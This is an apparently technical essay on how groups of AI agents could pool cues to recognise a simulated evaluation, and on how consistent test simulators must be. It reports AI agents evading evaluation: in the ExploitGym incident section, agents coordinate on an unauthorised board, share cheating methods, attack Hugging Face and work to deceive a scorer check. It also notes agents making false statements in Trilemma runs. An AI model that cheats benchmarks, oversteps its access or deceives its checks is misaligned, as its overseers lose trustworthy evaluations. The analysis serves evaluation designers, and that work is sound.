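Messages between agents can also be wrong. Bounhar and colleagues add noise to the channel and let the number of transmissions grow more slowly than the number of observations. If the noise can turn any signal into any other, the remote sensor does not improve the error exponent beyond what the receiver could achieve with its own observations. If at least one received signal can come from some transmitted signals but not others, the exponent is the same as for a noiseless link. When each view looks normal alone, the exponent is zero in both cases.

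Communication errors limit how strong the evidence in a message can be. If an agent reports "my records look normal" or "my records look odd", and the reader gets the opposite message 5% of the time, neither message can have a likelihood ratio above 0.95/0.05 = 19, even if the agent is certain. A message that the reader could never receive by mistake has no such limit. Reports in ordinary language resemble the noisy case, since one agent can misread a calendar and another can misread the first agent's report.

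*Multi-Sensor Distributed Hypothesis Testing in the Low-Power Regime* (Bouette and Wigger, 2025) extends this result from one sensor to two that share a channel. The exponent is again no better than the receiver's own for Gaussian noise with a tight power limit, and for discrete channels in which every pair of inputs can produce every output. The exceptions are channels in which some inputs rule out some outputs.

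A limit on average communication is weaker than the same limit on every session. Bounhar and colleagues find that the remote sensor remains useful over a fully noisy channel if the limit applies only to its expected transmission cost. The sensor stays silent while its observations look normal and sends a long, reliable alarm when they don't, which happens so rarely that the average hardly changes. Similarly, if agents exchange ten words per session on average, a builder can't conclude that they will exchange only ten after one of them finds something odd.

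### Shared boards, trees and chains

The pattern of communication determines which agents' evidence reaches the final decision. On a shared board, every agent reads every report. In a tree, agents report to team leaders, who report to a manager. In a chain, each agent hears only from the one before it.

A tree can be almost as good as a board, even though every leader compresses what it hears. Tay and colleagues explain this with two leaders who each hear from half the agents and send one bit to the manager. The manager decides "real" only if both leaders do. If each leader keeps its false-alarm rate below half the permitted level, the manager's rate stays within the limit. The manager misses a test only if both leaders miss it. Each leader misses with probability of about e^(−ND/2), where D is the evidence that one agent's report provides against a miss. Multiplying the two gives about e^(−ND),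 the same as if all N agents reported directly.

Tay and colleagues prove that much larger trees also match direct reporting under three conditions. The number of levels must stay bounded, almost all agents must be at the bottom, and the group must hold its false-alarm rate fixed while reducing its misses. If both kinds of error must fall exponentially, even the tree with two leaders does worse than direct reporting. Trees also do worse if each leader relays reports from only two agents, however many leaders there are. The result holds in the limit of very large groups, and a tree may approach that limit slowly.

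When agents pass one-bit messages along a chain, the error rate does not fall exponentially with the number of agents, N. *Error Probability Bounds for M-ary Relay Trees* (2012) contrasts this with direct reporting, where it does, and cites an intermediate case, a type of relay tree in which the exponent grows only as √N. For chains, *Hypothesis Testing in Feedforward Networks with Broadcast Failures* (2012) gives a strategy whose error rate falls roughly as 1/N, under suitable assumptions about what each agent observes.

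The table shows how often the final decision is wrong with 100 agents and δ = 0.2, if half of all sessions are tests. In the chain, each agent combines its score with the previous agent's best guess and passes on its own best guess.

| Pattern | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| One agent alone | 46% |
| Board, full scores | 16% |
| Board, one bit each | 21% |
| Ten teams of ten; leaders read full scores and send one bit | 22% |
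| Ten teams of ten; agents and leaders each send one bit | 27% |
| Chain, one bit at each step | 37–38% |

The last agent in the chain is about as accurate as ten agents who pool everything. As the guess becomes more reliable, fewer agents have strong enough evidence to change it. The hundredth agent changes the guess only if its score lies about 2.5 standard deviations on the other side of zero, so most agents just pass the guess on.

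The loss comes from limiting how much each agent can pass on. If each agent adds its log-likelihood ratio to a running total and passes on the total, the last agent knows as much as a reader of the board. A rough total can be enough. *Bayesian Design of Tandem Networks for Distributed Detection With Multi-bit Sensor Decisions* (2014) reports simulations in which four-bit messages worked almost as well as unlimited ones, in chains of up to 20 members with weak signals and up to ten with stronger ones. Arranging agents in a chain therefore gives a builder little protection if the agents pass on detailed notes.

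Agents can combine evidence without a board or a leader. *Distributed Detection over Random Networks* (2010) studies groups whose members repeatedly average their evidence with their neighbours'. With large amounts of data, these groups do as well as a central decision-maker if information spreads through the network fast enough.

### Opinions that hide the evidence

A board on which agents post verdicts without evidence can produce an information cascade, in which agents follow earlier verdicts and stop contributing their own observations. Suppose half of all sessions are tests, and each agent has one private sign that is right 60% of the time. The agents post verdicts in turn. If an agent's sign and the earlier verdicts balance exactly, the agent posts the verdict its own sign supports.

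If the first two agents both post "test", the third should too, even if its own sign suggests real use, because two signs outweigh one. Later agents therefore can't tell from its verdict what it saw, so the fourth agent and every one after it are in the same position as the third. If the first two disagree, their signs cancel and the process starts again with the next pair.

Two agents are both right with probability 0.36 and both wrong with probability 0.16. The group therefore settles on the wrong verdict with probability 0.16/(0.36 + 0.16), or 31%, however many agents join. If 100 agents posted their signs instead, the majority would be wrong about 2% of the time. When a log shows 100 agents agreeing that they are in a test, the evidence may come from only two of them. Real evidence varies in strength, so an agent with an unusually clear sign can break a cascade. As in the chain, though,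 such agents become rare.

Repeated reports cause a different error. Suppose one agent notices an oddity with a likelihood ratio of 3 and posts it, and four others mention it in their messages. With starting odds of 1 to 9, the oddity raises the probability of a test from 10% to 25%. A manager agent that treats the five messages as independent observations multiplies the odds by 3⁵ = 243 and gets 96%. In a tree, the same error occurs if a leader's summary includes a report that the manager has already read.

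If agents repeated every report equally often, the ranking of sessions would stay the same and only their confidence would be wrong. Uneven repetition also reduces detection power. If the group counts agent i's report wᵢ times, then

pooled d′ = δ × Σwᵢ / √(Σwᵢ²)

Suppose a group of 100 agents with δ = 0.2 counts five agents' reports 20 times each and the rest once. Pooled d′ drops from 2.00 to 0.85, as if only 18 agents had reported. The agents can correct this error, unlike noise that they all share, by naming who first saw each oddity.

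### Records that outlast a run

Agents can pool their observations without running at the same time. If a notes file or message archive survives from one run of a simulation to the next, later agents can add their observations to those of earlier ones. N is then the number of agents that have contributed since someone last cleared the record.

The table assumes ten agents per run and, as before, either δ = 0.2 or a 1% chance that an agent meets a decisive cue. It also assumes that the runs are either all tests or all real, and that each agent makes a new, independent observation.

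| Runs on record | Agents | AUC from faint cues | Chance of at least one decisive cue | Pairs of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.67 | 10% | 45 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.84 | 39% | 1,225 |
| 20 | 200 | 0.98 | 87% | 19,900 |

If agents in tests and real sessions write to the same record, they can't simply add up the evidence in it, because it concerns different sessions. Verdicts are also a poor substitute for observations in such a record. If agents in the first run leave only a note that the office is simulated, agents in the next twenty runs may all repeat it, producing a cascade spread over time.

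Restarting every run from the same saved office would stop private cues from accumulating, because later agents would see the same files as earlier ones. But it would create an obvious comparison cue. An agent that finds notes from 20 earlier runs, all dated the same Monday and all describing the first payment of invoice 118, can tell from the date and invoice number alone that something is wrong.

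## What language-model agents do when they can pool evidence

The calculations so far assume that agents tell each other what they saw and combine it sensibly, but language models often fail to share what they saw. To measure how much this matters, researchers could put groups of different sizes in the same simulated office, limit how much the agents write to each other, and record how well each group tells tests from real use. Four pieces of research from 2026 are relevant, but none runs this experiment, so they provide only indirect evidence of how well groups recognise a simulation. Two measure how well agents pool facts to answer a question, one counts the agents in a shared simulation that suspected a test, and one investigates a real case in which more than a thousand agents pooled what they had learned about a benchmark.

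### Facts that nobody mentions

Psychologists have long studied a group task called a hidden profile, in which the facts that every member has favour a wrong answer. Other facts, each known to only one member, favour the right answer when combined. The members don't know that their information differs. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) assembled 65 such tasks into HiddenBench, a benchmark for groups of language-model agents.

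In one task, four agents choose between a hill, a town behind a tunnel and a city across a bridge. They all know that the town and the city are well prepared for visitors and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to the hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. These facts rule out the bridge only when combined. The other two agents hold a similar pair of facts about the tunnel, so the hill is the right choice.

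A well-built simulated office has much the same structure. Everything that all the agents can see looks real, and the signs of simulation are spread across what they see separately. The facts about the river and the dam also resemble a comparison cue, because each is harmless until someone compares the two.

The researchers wrote three of the tasks themselves, took five from studies of human groups, and had GPT-4.1 generate the other 57. They kept a generated task only if agents given all the facts answered correctly at least 80% of the time and agents given only their own facts did so at most 20% of the time. A group that fails such a task has usually failed to communicate, since the question is not too hard for agents that have all the facts.

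Across 15 models, groups whose members each had only some of the facts were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1%, 31 points below its score with full information. GPT-5-Nano gained nothing from discussion. People have the same difficulty to a lesser degree. On the three handwritten tasks, discussion raised the accuracy of human groups from 12.5% to 38.5%, compared with 60.4% for people with all the facts. GPT-4.1 groups rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when the model had all the facts.

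To find out whether agents were failing to share facts or failing to use them, Li and colleagues changed how the agents communicated on 18 of the tasks.

| How the agents communicated | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Discussion, with an extra agent summarising each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two rounds of exchanging facts and objections, then a vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
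| Every agent posts all its facts in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Both models combined the facts almost perfectly once all the agents had posted them, but in ordinary discussion the agents didn't post them. Agents running on the weaker models agreed on an answer before the private facts came up, while those running on the best models said when a colleague's point was new to them and asked what else the others knew.

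Instructions to the agents helped only partly. On the three handwritten tasks, GPT-4.1 groups reached 36.7% when told that their information might differ, and 46.7% when told to share everything. In the third row of the table, the agents followed a more specific procedure, in which each gave one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading answer might be wrong. This raised GPT-4.1 from about 4% to 80%, even though the agents were not told that their information differed. A small change in how agents run their meetings can therefore remove most of the poor pooling, so a builder can't treat it as a fixed property of a model.

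### More agents and longer discussions

HiddenBench also varied the number of agents and the length of the discussion, but it still measured whether groups answered a question correctly. With GPT-4.1, groups of three were right 51.4% of the time, groups of four 32.1%, and groups of seven 2.3%. This seems to contradict the theory, in which detection improves as more agents join.

The study's design partly explains why larger groups did worse. The researchers generated new tasks for groups of more than four, and used only five tasks for each size, so group size and task changed together. Groups of six did better than groups of five (28.3% against 18.0%), which suggests that the particular tasks mattered considerably. Hidden-profile tasks also differ from test recognition. Each agent added to a hidden profile holds another fact that the group needs, which creates another way to fail. In a simulated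 office, an extra agent gives the group another chance to notice a flaw, and a single flaw may be enough to reveal the simulation. The result is therefore good evidence that larger groups leave more unsaid, but much weaker evidence that they would be worse at recognising a test.

The closest equivalent to a bandwidth limit in this experiment is the number of discussion rounds. Accuracy was 10.8% after five rounds, 23.3% after fifteen and 13.3% after twenty. Li and colleagues suggest that long discussions reinforce a wrong consensus. That may be right, but the experiment used three tasks, and the drop from fifteen rounds to twenty is not much larger than the uncertainty in the two figures.

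A simple extension of the earlier formulas shows what silence does to detection. Suppose that each agent passes on what it saw with probability m, independently of the others. Only about mN agents then contribute private cues, so

pooled d′ ≈ δ√(mN)

For 100 agents with δ = 0.2, an m of 20% lowers d′ from 2.00 to 0.89 and AUC from 0.92 to 0.74.

Comparison cues behave differently because only one of the two agents has to post its entry for the other to check it against its own copy. If each agent has a 20% chance of mentioning a contract's terms, the chance that at least one of two agents with conflicting copies does so is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. With ten agents, one of which has a wrong copy, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The group then learns of the contradiction if the agent with the wrong copy reads another agent's post and objects, or if another agent reads its post and objects. Agents'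 reticence therefore protects a builder least when many agents share the same record.

### Asking the quietest agent

In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the failure that HiddenBench exposed. Their system adds a controller that decides what kind of message the group needs next and which agent should write it. The controller never answers the question itself.

After each message, every agent reports how likely it thinks each answer is. The controller summarises the state of the discussion in six numbers and combines them into one score, where lower is better:

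J = α_H·H + α_D·D + α_R·R − α_G·G + α_C·C + α_P·P

H is the group's uncertainty and D is the disagreement among its members. R measures how much the last message repeated, and G measures how much new evidence it added. C is the length of the discussion so far. P is a penalty for premature consensus, which applies when the group becomes more than 70% confident early even though the last message added little. The α's are fixed weights.

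The controller then picks one of four kinds of message. It can have an agent challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, supply a fact that nobody has mentioned, or contribute evidence after a long silence. For the first two, it chooses the agent whose beliefs differ most from the group's. For the other two, it chooses the agent that has spoken least, on the assumption that it is most likely to have unshared facts.

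Before adding a message to the discussion, the system checks the controller's choice. It generates the message each alternative would have produced, calculates how much each would improve J, and replaces the controller's choice if that choice falls too far short of the best. The researchers set the permitted shortfall using conformal prediction, so that in each round the controller's choice stays within it with a probability of at least 1 − α (this α is a chosen error rate, unrelated to the weights). The guarantee covers the next step's effect on J, not whether the group's final answer is right.

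On HiddenBench tasks, averaged over 12 models, the best version of the controller used simple fixed rules and was right 83% of the time, compared with 26% for agents that spoke in a fixed order. It even scored 13 points higher than single agents that had all the facts. Versions in which a language model or a small neural network made the choice scored between 77% and 80%.

The controller and the fixed order may have been scored on different sets of tasks. The controller's scores are all multiples of 1/45, whereas the fixed order's scores, which Babu and colleagues took from the baseline, fit the full 65 tasks. That difference alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 57 points, and the same rules also scored higher on a separate set of travel-planning problems, at 65% compared with 50% for the fixed order.

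Newer models can also pool evidence poorly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was right 95% of the time when given all the facts, but 43% when its agents had to pool them by speaking in a fixed order. With the rule-based controller, it solved every task.

Babu and colleagues removed one kind of message at a time, and accuracy fell most when they removed messages asking an agent that had said little for its evidence. A manager agent in the simulated office might make the same request in any weekly meeting because good managers do, even if it didn't suspect a simulation. But Consilience directs a discussion towards a question with a known list of answers, and no agent in the office has asked whether the office is real. A manager agent would ask about invoices and deadlines, so its questions would mainly bring out oddities that affect the work.

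### Suspicion in a shared workspace

In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) built something close to the office in the running example. Five agents share a simulated company's message system and task board. Four act for the employees Alice, Bob, Carol and Dan, and the fifth acts for a manager, Mary. Alice and Carol have each told friends privately that they refuse to work with Bob because he has harassed them. One of them must still share a task with him, and Dan's agent keeps asking for reasons. The researchers mainly studied what agents do when they cannot be honest, keep the secret and finish the job all at once, but they also counted how many agents suspected a test.

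The count covers 350 agents from seven open-weight models, with ten runs per model and five agents per run, all using the same model. An AI judge first flagged 140 agents as possibly aware, and another judge listed 3,768 relevant sentences from them. A further check removed sentences that correctly described the agents' situation. For example, an agent can note that its colleague is also an AI, or that it wakes up when a message arrives, without having realized that the test is simulated. Only 38% of the sentences remained after this check. A builder who searched transcripts without it would greatly overcount remarks that show awareness.

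Of the 350 agents, 90 (26%) treated the situation, the people or the data as invented for them. Another 38 (11%) noticed only that the environment was simulated, mostly because the clock advanced a few seconds with every tool call.

| Model | Suspected a test | Noticed only a simulated environment |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68% | 2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 18% | 4% |
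| GLM-5.3-Flash | 8% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 6% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 4% | 36% |
| Kimi-K3 | 2% | 6% |

The two DeepSeek models account for 71 of the 90 suspicious agents, so few individual models have a rate near the overall 26%. That figure also includes only suspicion that a model expressed in words. The data include no comparison with real workplaces, so neither d′ nor AUC can be calculated from them.

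Suspicion also varied by role. Dan's agent suspected a test in 26 of the 70 runs and Carol's in 24, but Mary's in only 11. The agents in each run were copies of one model, so the differences must come from what each one saw and did, or from chance. Dan's agent, which ran the discussion and questioned everyone, was also much more likely than the other employees' agents to doubt that the people were real.

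The published analysis counts suspicious agents but does not report whether suspicion passed from one agent to another. If each DeepSeek-V4-Flash agent independently had a 74% chance of suspecting a test, all five would suspect one in 22% of runs. A higher share could mean that messages spread the suspicion, or that some runs contained stronger cues that every agent saw. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to check whether agents became suspicious after reading a suspicious message, or compare these runs with runs in which the agents could not write to each other.

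Suspecting a test seems to have had little effect on whether agents made false or misleading statements. Among Alice's and Carol's agents, 83% of those that suspected a test made such statements, compared with 74% of those that showed no awareness. Taraz and colleagues attributed most of the gap to differences between models. With only 41 suspicious agents in this comparison, they could rule out a large effect but not a modest one.

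### What the agents worked out about each other

Other parts of *Trilemma* are more relevant to pooling, although the hidden fact is a colleague's dislike, not a simulation. One analysis followed Bob's agent, which initially knew nothing of the harassment. In 32 of the 70 runs, Alice's or Carol's agent gave away that Bob was the obstacle, and in 29 of those Bob's agent then explicitly considered that a colleague was avoiding him. In about half of those 29, it had to fill in a vague statement itself, for example by working out that Bob was the only other person on the task. In the 38 runs where nobody gave the secret away, it considered the idea in eight and had dismissed it by the end in six of those.

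As in HiddenBench, an agent readily draws the right conclusion from someone else's partial statement but rarely reaches and keeps it on its own. If the same is true of simulation cues, the first remark anyone posts about them in a simulated office matters most, even if it isn't explicit.

The agents also checked each other's claims. In a related set of 82 runs with stricter rules on confidentiality, an AI judge found 187 cases in which one agent suspected or concluded that another was being untruthful. In 95 of them, the doubted statement misreported what someone had said or agreed to earlier. For example, one agent presented a division of tasks as settled when nobody had agreed to it. Taraz and colleagues report that agents made 62% of their doubts public, raised another 18% only with the employee they worked for, and kept the rest to themselves.

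These agents notice when an account conflicts with a record, and they mention it more often than not. If agents shared simulation cues at the same rate, m would be 0.62, and the group of 100 would have a d′ of 1.57 instead of 2.00. But agents may well be more willing to challenge a colleague who wants something from them than to report an odd timestamp.

The judge collected only cases in which an agent blamed a colleague. Agents could also blame a colleague for a contradiction that the simulator caused. If the purchasing agent quotes 45 days from a contract and the invoice agent reads 30 in the same contract, the obvious inference is that the purchasing agent is mistaken or lying. Some agents in the main runs did blame the scenario instead, and the awareness analysis found 64 sentences that attributed a particular message or timestamp to it. There are no figures on which explanation agents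 prefer when both are available, and a builder would need them to predict how agents will respond to a mismatch.

### Over a thousand agents and one scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI ran large numbers of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skills. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of secret data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but many began exchanging messages on a shared board that nobody had authorised. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reconstructs what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It sent two employees and a contractor to work at OpenAI for six days, where they examined the board's contents and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning.

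About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 times. Early on, agents posted many questions and requests. Later, they mostly shared findings and ideas, most of which were about ways to cheat. About 700 agents eventually joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concludes that their main aim was to learn how the benchmark scored them.

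Agents with the same task found each other and formed teams with their "exact duplicates". One agent had decided, correctly in METR's view, that its task was impossible. About ten hours after this agent started the board, a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself and asked for its notes. The first agent sent a file of findings and unfinished projects, and the newcomer later coordinated hundreds of other agents. When investigators sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

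The messages could be very short. METR often saw agents immediately understand a post that seemed to lack the necessary context, and suggests this was because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. A limit on message length may therefore restrict such agents less than a builder would expect from the number of bits, because the reader already has much of the context.

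Agents that pooled evidence also learned things that no single agent could have learned alone. Some agents took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, so that others could learn how the evaluation worked. Others specialised or kept shared tools running. One agent suggested how to calculate the secret data for any task, and a later agent confirmed the method by comparing a calculated value with a real one.

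### A belief that a thousand agents shared and nobody needed

The agents had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded from it that a second check of their transcripts would disqualify any agent that had not used the intended weakness. According to METR, OpenAI had never implemented that check. An agent could have passed by submitting the calculated answer.

METR estimates that most activity on the board from the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face began was aimed at deceiving the imagined check or hiding earlier cheating from it. When the first agent handed over its notes, it told its successor, as an established fact, that the scorer was strict about how agents obtained the answer.

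Both of the earlier explanations for errors in large groups fit this case. The belief came from a single document, so a thousand agents holding it counted as roughly one independent observer. Agents also passed on the conclusion without the evidence, much as in an information cascade. The belief also discouraged the obvious experiment, because agents thought that merely seeing a calculated answer would disqualify them. They sometimes warned newcomers not to look at one.

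The group handled another mistaken idea better. The main coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's computers might also be running the programs the agents had to break into. It sent agents to look for a connection and asked them to report negative results too. They found nothing, and the coordinator appeared to drop the idea, although its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget. Asking for negative results avoids one cause of false alarms in large groups, which is that agents report oddities but not the checks that found nothing.

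Agents also misjudged how independent other agents were. The one that started the board apparently believed that the others had all discovered messaging at the same time, and did not fully realize that its own posts had inspired them. Counting their arrival as many separate discoveries would be the same mistake as a manager agent counting five repetitions of one report as five observations.

The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and caught it making errors and adopting the agents' point of view. They warn that its summaries may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. They also found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. During the period studied, the agents never found a general way to defeat the scoring.

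### Knowing that a task is a test

The agents already knew that their tasks came from a benchmark, and they had read the paper about it. They didn't know how the benchmark scored their work, so they pooled evidence about that. None of this shows a group working out that its world was simulated.

Because of this difference, the same observation can mean different things to different agents. For the invoice agent in a simulated office, meeting a second invoice agent with the same name, desk and unfinished work would be one of the strongest comparison cues possible. A duplicate was unsurprising to an ExploitGym agent because developers often run the same benchmark task many times, and the agent treated the duplicate as a useful colleague.

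An agent can know that its task is a test without knowing which parts of its surroundings are real. The company that these agents attacked, for example, was real. Taraz and colleagues cite a 2026 incident report from the UK AI Security Institute in which agents repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation and explained away evidence that they were acting on the real internet with real people. In terms of the earlier formulas, they started with high odds of a simulation and gave too little weight to evidence against it.

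Still, the ExploitGym agents used skills that a group would need to discover a simulation. They asked who else had seen a record, compared copies, shared notes with later arrivals and tested explanations, all without anyone having asked them to work together. Their failure over the imagined check suggests that a group could also agree that its office is simulated, or that it is real, because of one bad source.

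### Why the experiments and the incident differ

Four agents in HiddenBench often fail to exchange four facts, whereas about 1,200 agents in the incident organised research programmes. The experiments are better evidence about causes, because the researchers changed one condition at a time and knew the right answer, while the incident had no comparison group. The incident also came to light because the pooling had serious consequences, and nobody would have investigated agents that ignored each other. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents in the experiments where the incident occurred, and only about 1,200 of them used the board. The incident therefore shows that extensive pooling can happen, but not how often.

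Differences between the models may explain part of the contrast. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face ran on an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included collaboration in some cases. Time probably mattered too, since HiddenBench groups had at most twenty rounds, while many ExploitGym agents ran for days.

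The agents also had different reasons for talking. In a hidden profile, the shared facts already suggest an answer, so the agents don't sense that anything is missing, and they stop once they agree. Many of the ExploitGym agents, by contrast, had impossible tasks. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the intended weakness. The first message on the main board came from a stuck agent asking for ideas.

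An agent in a simulated office may likewise behave like a HiddenBench agent while its work goes smoothly, and start asking its colleagues questions when it gets stuck. No experiment has tested this, but it would matter for tests that deliberately block an agent's work. Suppose a builder wants to see whether the invoice agent skips an approval, so he arranges for the approver never to reply. The agent may then ask the purchasing agent and the scheduling agent whether they have heard from the approver, what their calendars show for that day and which version of the contract they have. Each answer would let it compare its own view of the shared state with a colleague's.

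## How consistent a test has to be

How consistent a simulator must be depends on how much detection its builder will accept. Suppose the limit is a pooled d′ of 0.5. The group's AUC is then 0.64, and if it accepts false alarms in 5% of real sessions, it detects 13% of tests. For normally distributed scores, a d′ of 0.5 provides an average of 0.5²/2 = 0.125 nats of evidence, which multiplies the odds of a test by about 1.13. The 0.5 limit is a judgement call, and a builder whose agents behave very differently once they suspect a test should set a lower one.

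### What each agent may notice alone

When agents pool independent private cues, pooled d′ is δ√N. Each agent's detectability must therefore satisfy

δ ≤ 0.5/√N

The limit is 0.25 for 4 agents, 0.1 for 25 and 0.05 for 100.

Laboratories often measure the realism win rate, which is closely related to δ. A judge model compares one simulated and one real transcript and picks the more realistic one. The win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the simulated transcript, so 50% means it can't tell them apart. The judge is right with probability Φ(δ/√2), the same formula as for AUC. The three limits therefore correspond to win rates of at least 43%, 47.2% and 48.6%.

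Most published win rates are far lower. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, studied audits in which one model invents the scenario and the tool responses for another. Win rates for four target models ranged from 1% to 14%, and rose to between 6% and 26% after the researchers made the audits more realistic. A win rate of 26% corresponds to a δ of 0.91, which is too high even for a single agent. Part of the gap comes from the audits' subject matter, because the judge compared them with unrelated real conversations. But when the researchers recreated 50 real coding sessions and compared each with its original, neither of their two methods alone reached a 20% win rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8.

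OpenAI has come much closer. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports a win rate of 49.5% for simulated versions of employees' coding sessions. That would meet the limit for 100 agents if the agents notice no more than the judge did. But the judge compared only the last turn of one agent's session, so it could not have found any comparison cues.

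The limit on δ is too strict if the agents' cues are correlated or the agents don't share all of them. With 100 agents and a correlation of 0.05, the effective number of agents is 16.8 and the limit rises from 0.05 to 0.12. If each agent passes on only 62% of what it notices, the limit is 0.064. The limit is too lax if agents can read notes from earlier runs, because N then includes every agent that contributed to the notes. With ten agents per run and twenty runs, the limit falls to 0.035.

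It is also too lax for rare cues that are conclusive on their own. To keep the chance that any of 100 agents sees such a cue below 5%, each agent's chance must be below about 0.05%. If each agent makes 500 tool calls, such a cue can appear in at most about one call in a million.

Limits this low are hard to verify one agent at a time, because a δ of 0.05 is two standard errors above zero only after about 3,200 tests and 3,200 real cases. A builder can instead run the whole group of 100 agents in 32 tests and 32 real sessions and measure pooled d′ directly. This takes the same number of agent runs and doesn't assume that the agents' cues are independent.

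### Contradictions that should not occur at all

Real systems almost never produce some contradictions, such as two copies of a contract with the same version number and different payment terms. If N agents each have a copy of k facts, and a given copy is wrong with probability η, the chance of at least one wrong copy is about Nkη. Keeping it under 5% requires

η < 0.05/(Nk)

For 50 agents and 20 facts, the limit is 0.00005, or one wrong copy in 20,000. If errors arise separately for each pair of agents, there are 24,500 comparisons that can fail, and the limit for each is about two failures in a million.

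A builder can check this without running any agents, because the simulator has access to every view. A program can generate all the copies and compare them. The builder can be 95% confident that η is below 0.00005 if the program checks about 60,000 independent copies, or 60 sessions' worth, without finding an error.

This limit is too strict if the agents never discuss most of the facts, since it counts every wrong copy as one they will find. It is too lax if k includes only the facts the builder planned, because agents can ask about anything, and each unplanned question that two of them ask adds a shared fact. Ordinary software bugs also cause contradictions that no list of facts would include. In one experiment by Taraz and colleagues, the calendar tool returned an empty day when an agent's query started and ended on the same date. This misled an agent about its employee's free time in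 8 of 140 runs. A colleague who asked for the whole week would presumably have seen the meetings.

### Mismatches that should be as common as in real use

For mismatches that real systems also produce, such as calendars that have not yet updated, the target is the real rate. Let p be the mismatch rate in real use, s the rate in the simulator and M the number of independent comparisons. The Poisson formula gives average evidence of M[s ln(s/p) − s + p]. When s is close to p, this is approximately M(s − p)²/(2p). If the builder allows B nats of evidence, then

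|s − p| ≤ √(2pB/M)

With p = 1% and B = 0.125, the simulator's rate must be within 0.5 percentage points of the real one for 100 comparisons, and within 0.05 points for 10,000.

Bandwidth affects how consistent the test has to be because it limits the number of comparisons, M. In private conversations, each comparison requires a message. If a comparison takes ten bits, 1,000 bits allow 100 comparisons and 100,000 bits allow 10,000, so a hundred times the bandwidth makes the permitted difference ten times smaller. On a shared board, every other agent can check its own copy against a single post. If the N agents post r different records that they all hold, M is r(N − 1), so adding agents makes the permitted difference smaller even if the number of posts stays the same.

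The table gives all three limits, using 20 shared facts for the error rate and a real mismatch rate of 1% for the last two columns.

| Agents | Largest δ per agent | Largest error rate per copy | Permitted difference, 20 records posted | Permitted difference, 500 records posted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.063% | 0.65 points | 0.13 points |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.010% | 0.23 points | 0.05 points |
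| 100 | 0.05 | 0.0025% | 0.11 points | 0.02 points |

A builder doesn't always have to imitate real errors. A simulator with no mismatches reveals Mp nats, so it stays within the allowance for up to B/p comparisons. That is only 12 comparisons if the real mismatch rate is 1%, but about 32,000 at the rate that Facebook's engineers measured for posts and users. Perfect consistency is therefore a reasonable target for database records, but not for calendars that people update by hand.

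Agents learn less from a count of mismatches if one wrong copy causes many of them, if real mismatches come in bursts, or if the agents don't know the real rate. In any of these cases, the permitted differences in the table are too strict.

The permitted differences are too lax if the simulator has the right overall rate of mismatches, say 1%, but they occur in signed contracts instead of calendars, or never disappear. Evidence from mismatches also adds to evidence from private cues, so a builder who splits the 0.125 nats equally between the two must divide both the limit on δ and the permitted difference by √2.

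### One log and one clock

The most direct way to prevent contradictions is to record every event once, in order, and generate all views from that log. When the invoice agent opens a contract appendix that doesn't exist yet, the simulator writes the text into the log before showing it, so the purchasing agent later gets the same text. *AgentWorld* (2026), a simulator for testing agents that retrieve information, has several parts of this design. Its engine checks each action, carries it out as a single transaction and records what changed. It also keeps a permanent record that allows replay.

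A log alone doesn't determine which agent sees which event, or when. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) proposes a formal design in which a visibility mechanism controls what each agent sees and a separate scheduler controls when and in what order agents act. With this separation, a builder who finds two views that differ can check whether a visibility rule or a delay explains the difference, and treat it as a bug if neither does.

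The main drawback of strict ordering is that it is slow. If 50 agents must act one after another, a run takes up to 50 times as long as if they all worked in parallel. As a compromise, *E2SIM* (2026), a simulator of everyday human behaviour, gives all actors in a time slot the same frozen snapshot of the environment and merges their changes when everyone has finished. This is safe as long as messages also wait for the merge. Otherwise, an agent could announce a change that the shared snapshot doesn't contain yet.

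Developers of shared memory for real agents face a similar problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, argues that these developers need the formal terms for consistency from distributed systems. It also warns that checking each agent separately is not enough when stale or corrupt data can spread through their shared memory.

Test designers need to handle the clock as carefully as the log. Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, lists the signs from which an agent running a lunar habitat recognized that the habitat was simulated. Two readings in one shift had the same timestamp, sensor times counted up from zero, and the equipment showed zeros because the plant had never run. Habdank made each tool call advance the clock slightly, switched to calendar dates and ran the plant for 24 simulated hours before the agent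 took over.

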